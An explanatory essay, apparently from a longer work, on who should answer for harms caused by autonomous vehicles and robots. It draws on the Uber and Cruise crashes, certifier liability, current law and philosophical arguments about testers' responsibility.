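Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

Uber had made it easier for an operator to stop paying attention. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked footage of Vasquez before the crash.

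Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety but had no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, so nobody at the state had examined how Uber planned to manage the risk.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight.

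The order of these findings is open to question. The same report describes distraction as a typical result of supervising automation and says that people are "very poor" at monitoring such systems for failures. They also get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's last defence therefore depended on a task it should have expected people to do badly, although most would have done it better than an operator watching television.

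### One conviction

The NTSB's findings do not determine who is legally responsible. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), the attorney for that county, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought that Uber had taken enough care or that the law did not cover what it had done. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

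Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyers said that the television programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee, but the prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

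Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. Nobody was prosecuted for setting the braking limits, switching off Volvo's system or removing the second operator.

### How Cruise's fallback dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal, and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane with no operator on board. The driver fled. Cruise (2024), then majority-owned by General Motors, gave the California Public Utilities Commission an account of what followed. The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

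The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, at about 19 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the earlier collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent's criticism of the car is about what it did in the nine seconds after the impact.

Cruise had programmed its car to make an emergency stop and stay in place after hitting a person head-on, but to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a less severe side impact. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over.

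The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognise this. After a brief stop, it set off again with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The car stopped only because the software detected one wheel turning differently from the others and treated this as a vehicle fault. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

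Pulling over and stopping in place are both sensible fallbacks, and each could have passed its own test. The danger came from choosing between them based on poor information. Testers would have had to put a dummy under the car to find this problem. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that record could not show what they would do after hitting one.

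### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees had been told before the company briefed officials that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the leaders planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

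Accounts conflict over whether Cruise offered to show video to the California Public Utilities Commission during a call. The official who took the call stated in a declaration that the caller said the car had stopped immediately, and neither showed nor offered any video (CPUC, 2023). Cruise's employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the video. The firm did not interview regulators, so its report cannot settle the matter.

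NHTSA requires crash reports to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Its *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it in an update on 3 November. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. That conclusion looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

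| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended its permit for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 for the false report, and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

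The utilities commission fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). Together the fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

All three fines were for the company's disclosures. The DMV and NHTSA dealt with the driving itself in other ways. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit, calling the cars a danger to the public, and Cruise recalled all 950 of them for a software update a month after the crash (Newsday). NHTSA's order also required reports every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the safety benchmarks that would lead Cruise to expand or shrink its service, which is information outside testers rarely get.

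Prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its deferred prosecution agreement before November 2027. The employees Cruise identified as responsible have left the company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the robotaxis that the agreement was meant to make safer no longer carry passengers.

### Certifiers and the breast-implant cases

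Neither crash led to a test of whether an outside certifier can be held responsible. The closest well-known precedent is a breast implant case, which is useful only as an analogy. The French company PIP secretly filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which let PIP sell the implants across the European Union. PIP collapsed, so women who had received the implants sued the certifier.

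TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the products or read a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps needed to find out. Under the ruling, national law determines when a certifier must compensate patients.

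National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in 2020 that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The analogy is weakest on fraud, because PIP hid the silicone from its certifier, whereas a robot maker may honestly overlook a danger. It is stronger on what a certificate covers. TÜV Rheinland certified a quality system, and many patients took this as assurance about the implants. People could misread a certificate for a robot company's development process in the same way. Under the court's reasoning, a certifier that learned of repeated incidents could not simply rely on its earlier approval.

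### The safety engineer at Figure AI

A company's own engineers may notice a danger before outsiders do. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most detailed safety complaints. According to his lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also claims that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

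Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called his allegations falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court. His claims are allegations in a complaint, not court findings. The case also differs from the two crashes because Gruendel does not allege that a robot injured anyone. He alleges that Figure unlawfully dismissed him for saying that a robot could injure someone.

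### Who answers under current law

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in shifting responsibility from the person in the car to a company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the vehicle's driving while the system is in control. This immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers only authorised vehicles and hers was a prototype under test.

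The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false or misleading information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Individuals can also be liable. These offences address the kind of omission that Cruise made, but the scheme is not yet fully in operation. In 2025 the government set a target of full operation in the second half of 2027. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

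In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and makers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. This could greatly help someone injured by a robot whose logs only the maker can read. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a wheelchair user whom a robot merely blocked would get no compensation under it.

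The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, concerns whether a machine may go on sale. According to Le Fil Robotique, changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not postpone it. The rules depend on what a robot does, so the same humanoid may have to meet different standards on a production line and as a service robot. The regulation requires an outside body to assess products with safety functions that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Courts may then have to decide whether the duties in the breast-implant cases apply to robots.

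California holds companies to account mainly through permits. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. The state's vehicle code treats whoever switches on the self-driving system as the operator, even if nobody is in the driver's seat, and companies must show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Until 1 July 2026, police had no practical way to ticket a car without a driver. They can now issue the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with it.

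## What testers who set constraints should answer for

People at Uber deliberately chose to suppress the car's braking in Tempe, but nobody stood trial for that choice. Whether they should have been held responsible is a moral question as well as a legal one. The same question arises for every tester, meaning anyone who designs or runs tests, sets pass criteria or behavioural constraints, or certifies the result.

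Calling a tester responsible for an injury can mean several things. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) explains three of them with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, breaks the tube and kills her colleagues, she is causally responsible because she was part of what led to the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others may fairly blame or punish her. Her role responsibility is to carry out the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Legal responsibility is what courts and regulators can enforce, and it need not match the other kinds. For example, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and an engineer can deserve blame for doing something legal.

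### The argument for holding testers to account

The case against testers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testers decide what a robot may do.
2. They know, or could find out, the limits of their evidence.
3. They can withhold approval.
4. So they should answer for what happens within those limits.

Harm falls within the limits if the robot behaved as permitted in conditions the testers said their evidence covered. If they approved a robot for level floors and it crashes when a hospital sends it down a ramp, the hospital should answer for the crash.

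### Deciding what a robot may do

A tester who caps a robot's speed decides that it will never exceed the cap, even when going faster would help, though she doesn't choose its speed at a given moment. She is much less directly connected to harm that results from a bad choice the robot makes well below the cap. Testers also permit things by failing to forbid them. If nobody at Starship considered whether robots could wait on kerb ramps, the permission was an oversight, and it should be judged by whether a careful tester would have noticed it.

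Several people usually share these decisions. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no indicator lights for the captain. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, imagines a similar case with a self-driving car. Its software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up, and its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Kiener argues that the engineer, the owner and any tester who contributed are all answerable, because each had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Being answerable means they owe the victim an explanation, even if they weren't at fault.

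Although ten people can each give a full explanation, they cannot each pay the whole compensation. Kiener recognises the related difficulty that holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few people is unjust. One way to avoid this is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener's earlier article, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. Signing a release form could be such a declaration if the signer was free to refuse.

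### Harms nobody foresaw

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can be responsible only for what they can control, and that makers lose control of machines that keep learning in use. He imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The makers did not program it to gallop and may not have been able to predict that it would, so holding anyone responsible may be unfair.

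Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about future weapons that choose their own targets. Blaming the designers would be fair only if they had been negligent. If they had warned that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility would pass to the officer who used it anyway. But the more freely the weapon chose, the less fair it would be to blame the officer, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

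These arguments are less convincing when applied to people who set constraints. A tester who could never have predicted that the robot dog would gallop could still have capped its speed, and the cap would have covered every gait it might learn. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also denies that losing control removes responsibility. A driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he has a seizure and injures a cyclist, because he chose to take that risk. Owners of self-driving cars cannot predict a particular crash either, but they know that such cars can hit people. Testers usually know far more than owners about what can go wrong. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

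Even then, testers may be able to foresee how often something unexpected will happen. The delivery company that logged unexpected events could estimate that its robots would behave dangerously in a new kind of situation about once every 16 days, though nobody could predict what the next situation would be. If the company keeps operating and a robot hurts someone in an unprecedented way, its testers have to defend their judgement that this rate was acceptable, and cannot fairly say that nobody could have known. Testers approve a whole fleet, and the rate of harm is part of what they accept. Statistics therefore bear on their responsibility, although Matthias dismisses them on the true ground that a good average does not rule out a particular error.

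Other replies assign responsibility to someone who has accepted the risk. Gong (2025) would assign it mainly to people who voluntarily gave up control and expected to benefit from doing so. This fits a company that replaces a night nurse with a robot better than it fits a tester on a fixed salary. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that people in prestigious posts accept responsibility in advance as a condition of the post. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility in the military chain of command. A robot company could similarly name a release manager who answers for every approval. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm, but it doesn't show that the manager could have prevented it.

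Some philosophers doubt that the technology creates a new problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the responsibility gap to the older problems of many hands and collective agency, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces it to how we think about responsibility. If they are right, learning robots give testers no new excuse, but dividing blame among the testers is as hard as it was in the ferry case.

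### Testers who cannot refuse

A junior tester may know that the evidence is weak but have no power to stop the release. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in such positions to the part of a car that crumples to protect its passengers. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system, while the technology keeps its reputation.

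One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Two days earlier, a maintenance worker had left valves closed after a routine test, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. Early headlines blamed human error, but it later emerged that workers had instructions to test the valves and record the results in a way that cut corners and saved money. The worker was causally responsible, but someone else had decided how carefully to test.

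Testers can also put other people in this position through the pass criteria they choose. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly under certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. A tester puts a nurse in the same position by passing a care robot on condition that the nurse can take over within ten seconds, without testing whether nurses can do this at 3 a.m.

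*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents, describes blame of this kind as following "proximity rather than control". To control an outcome, people need the authority to halt the action, the relevant information, tools to change what happens, and time to use them. If testers lack these, the company should move the responsibility to whoever has them or give testers what they are missing.

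A company can be organized so that the test staff who know about a danger can't stop the release, and the executives who could stop it haven't heard about the danger. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "active responsibility gap" for cases where nobody is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent harm. Executives shouldn't escape blame by arranging not to hear about dangers, because finding out is part of their job. A tester without a veto should answer for her report, including any danger she left out of it, and whoever approved the release should answer for that decision.

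### Three standards for one care robot

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that testers should answer for the decision to approve. Luck also affects whether a decision leads to harm, so holding testers to account for outcomes needs a further argument. There are three standards to choose from:

- Outcomes (strict): the tester answers for any harm to which her decision contributed, however careful she was.
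- Quality of the work (negligence): she answers if she took less care than a competent tester would have taken.
- Truth of the claims: she answers if she claimed more than her evidence supported, or left out something important that she knew.

Suppose a care home has a robot that answers patients' call buttons at night and steadies them on the way to the toilet. A tester has capped its speed at 0.5 m/s to prevent injuries from collisions. One night, a patient 30 metres away presses his button, waits 45 seconds, gets up alone, falls and breaks his hip. The robot arrives after 60 seconds. At 0.8 m/s, it would have reached him in about 38 seconds, before he got up.

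Under the strict standard, the tester answers for the broken hip because a higher cap would probably have prevented it.

Under the negligence standard, her responsibility depends on how she chose the cap. If she tested only for collisions, she was careless, because a robot that answers calls has to arrive in time and she could have asked the nurses how long patients wait before getting up. If she timed patients in several care homes and found that hardly any got up within a minute, she probably took enough care.

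Under the truth standard, what she told the care home matters. "Safe for answering night calls" would be an unsupported claim if she had never looked at waiting times. "Tested for collisions at up to 0.5 m/s; response times not tested" would be accurate, and by Sparrow's reasoning the care home would answer for using the robot at night despite that warning. But the patient probably never saw the warning and had no other robot to choose.

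The strict standard may seem to encourage the most care, but the easiest way for an individual tester to meet it is to approve nothing. Suppose that the number of injuries per year in 100 care homes depends on the cap as follows:

| Speed cap | Injuries from collisions | Injuries from falls while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.8 m/s | 5 | 2 | 7 |
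| 1.0 m/s | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| No robot | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the tester answers only for collisions, the safest speed cap for her is 0.3 m/s, even though it leads to 15 injuries. If she also answers for patients who fall while waiting for the robot, her safest cap is 0.8 m/s. Even then, if she refuses to approve the robot, she answers for none of the 20 patients who fall while waiting for a nurse. A negligence standard should tolerate a cap of either 0.5 or 0.8 m/s, because in the table they differ by one injury a year across 100 homes, a difference no realistic trial before release could detect.

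The standards encourage different behaviour:

| Standard | Incentive to test | Incentive to disclose | Incentive to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Strong, if testing can prevent injuries | Weak, because a warning does not reduce what she answers for | Too weak, unless she also gains from the injuries a robot prevents |
| Quality of the work | Strong, but only up to what competent testers usually do | Mixed, because her records may prove care or reveal a lapse | Fairly strong once she has done the usual tests |
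| Truth of the claims | Weak, because she can truthfully say that she tested little | Strong | Strong, if she keeps her claims modest |

A company is better placed than its testers to meet the strict standard. It earns money from selling robots, so it has a reason to approve good ones, and it can insure itself against the injuries its robots cause. Individual testers should answer for the quality of their work as far as they had the time and authority to do it well, and always for the truth of their claims. A regulator can require a minimum set of tests so that testers can't meet the truth standard with a long list of things they didn't test.

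### Luck and hindsight

Suppose two testers choose the same cap on the same evidence, and a patient falls in only one of the care homes. Philosophers call this moral luck. Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an explanation and would wrong them if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. The unlucky tester likewise owes the patient an explanation that the lucky one does not owe anybody. But their work was equally good or bad, so any blame for its quality should be the same.

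People find this hard to do once they know the outcome. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They found that a harmful outcome made people judge the harm to have been more probable, and therefore judge the person more negligent. Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, found a similar effect when different groups of participants judged different outcomes. Legal training doesn't remove the problem. A study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

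Some of this change may be reasonable, and Nobes (2023) discusses whether hindsight bias or rational updating explains it better. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that patients fall while waiting for the robot once in 10,000 calls, and a 10% chance that they fall once in 1,000. If the robot's first call ends in a fall, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 53%. But if that fall is the only one in 10,000 calls, the reviewer should become more confident of the lower rate, since the higher rate would have produced about ten falls. Neither calculation shows what the tester could have known beforehand.

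Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias by judging the tester's work before they learn what happened. They could also receive a mix of files from robots that injured someone and robots that didn't. A strict standard avoids the problem of judging negligence, and a truth standard reduces it because the tester made her claims before the accident.

### When the maker pays the tester

A tester who depends on a robot maker for her next contract has a reason to pass its robots. Evidence from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this incentive matters a great deal. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment that changed this for some of the plants. According to the evaluation organisation 3ie, the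 trial covered 473 plants, 233 of them under the new system. The researchers assigned each of those 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

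Regulators could apply the same system to robot testing by assigning testers to makers and paying the testers from an industry levy. Repeat checks would work well for staged tests, such as whether a robot detects someone on the floor, because a second team could rerun them. They would work less well for claims about rare injuries, which a second team could not check in a few weeks. Outside testers often know less than the maker's own engineers about where a robot is likely to fail, so they need access to those engineers and their records.

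### Records, vetoes and compensation

Anyone who wants to judge a constraint fairly needs to know why somebody chose it. The tester could have kept a short record for the care robot's speed cap:

- Purpose: to prevent injuries from collisions.
- Evidence: 400 staged approaches at 0.5 m/s without an injury.
- Known cost: the robot takes 60 seconds to reach the furthest room.
- Not tested: whether patients wait that long.
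- Review: after three months of use, or after any fall while a patient is waiting.

Writing the fourth line might have prompted her to ask the nurses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that accountability works partly this way, because builders choose more carefully if they expect to answer for their choices.

An event recorder provides evidence of what the robot did. For the care robot, it should log the time of the call, the robot's position, the speed its software requested and the limit that applied. If the software requested 0.8 m/s and the monitor held it to 0.5, the cap delayed the robot. If the log instead showed a 20-second wait behind a laundry trolley, the robot would have come too late even at 0.8 m/s. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for systems of several autonomous agents, would use such records to work out what caused a particular harm. Elish's account of Air France Flight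 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, illustrates how much can depend on them. Investigators completed their inquiry after searchers found the aircraft's recorders in 2011. Robot makers usually hold their own logs, so investigators also need a right to read them and a way to detect whether they have been altered.

Testers can fairly answer for a release only if they have the power to stop it. If an executive overrules them, the executive should sign the approval and record the reasons. Testers should also give written reasons when they refuse a release, because the patients in the care-home example do worst if nobody approves the robot.

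A veto does little good if the tester can be fired for using it. Elish suggests that the culture at Three Mile Island, where management treated regulations as empty bureaucracy, may have discouraged workers from raising safety concerns. A company could let testers send objections directly to its board or regulator, and have an outside body review any dismissal that follows. Protection should cover mistaken objections made in good faith, since few people would speak up if they first had to be certain.

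Injured people should not have to wait for compensation until someone has established who was at fault. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxation. If each of the eight injuries at a cap of 0.5 m/s cost £50,000, a fund could cover them by charging each of the 100 care homes £4,000 a year. A flat charge on the homes would give the maker no reason to improve its robots, so the maker should pay a share that rises with the number of people its robots injure. Testers may also speak more openly about their mistakes if the patient's compensation doesn't depend on proving them negligent.

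*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that preventing a repetition doesn't always require punishment either, since an engineer may be able to correct the fault. For the care robot, the engineer might only need to raise the cap. But the patient may still want the tester to explain why the robot was so slow, and on Kiener's view she owes him that explanation even if she did nothing wrong.
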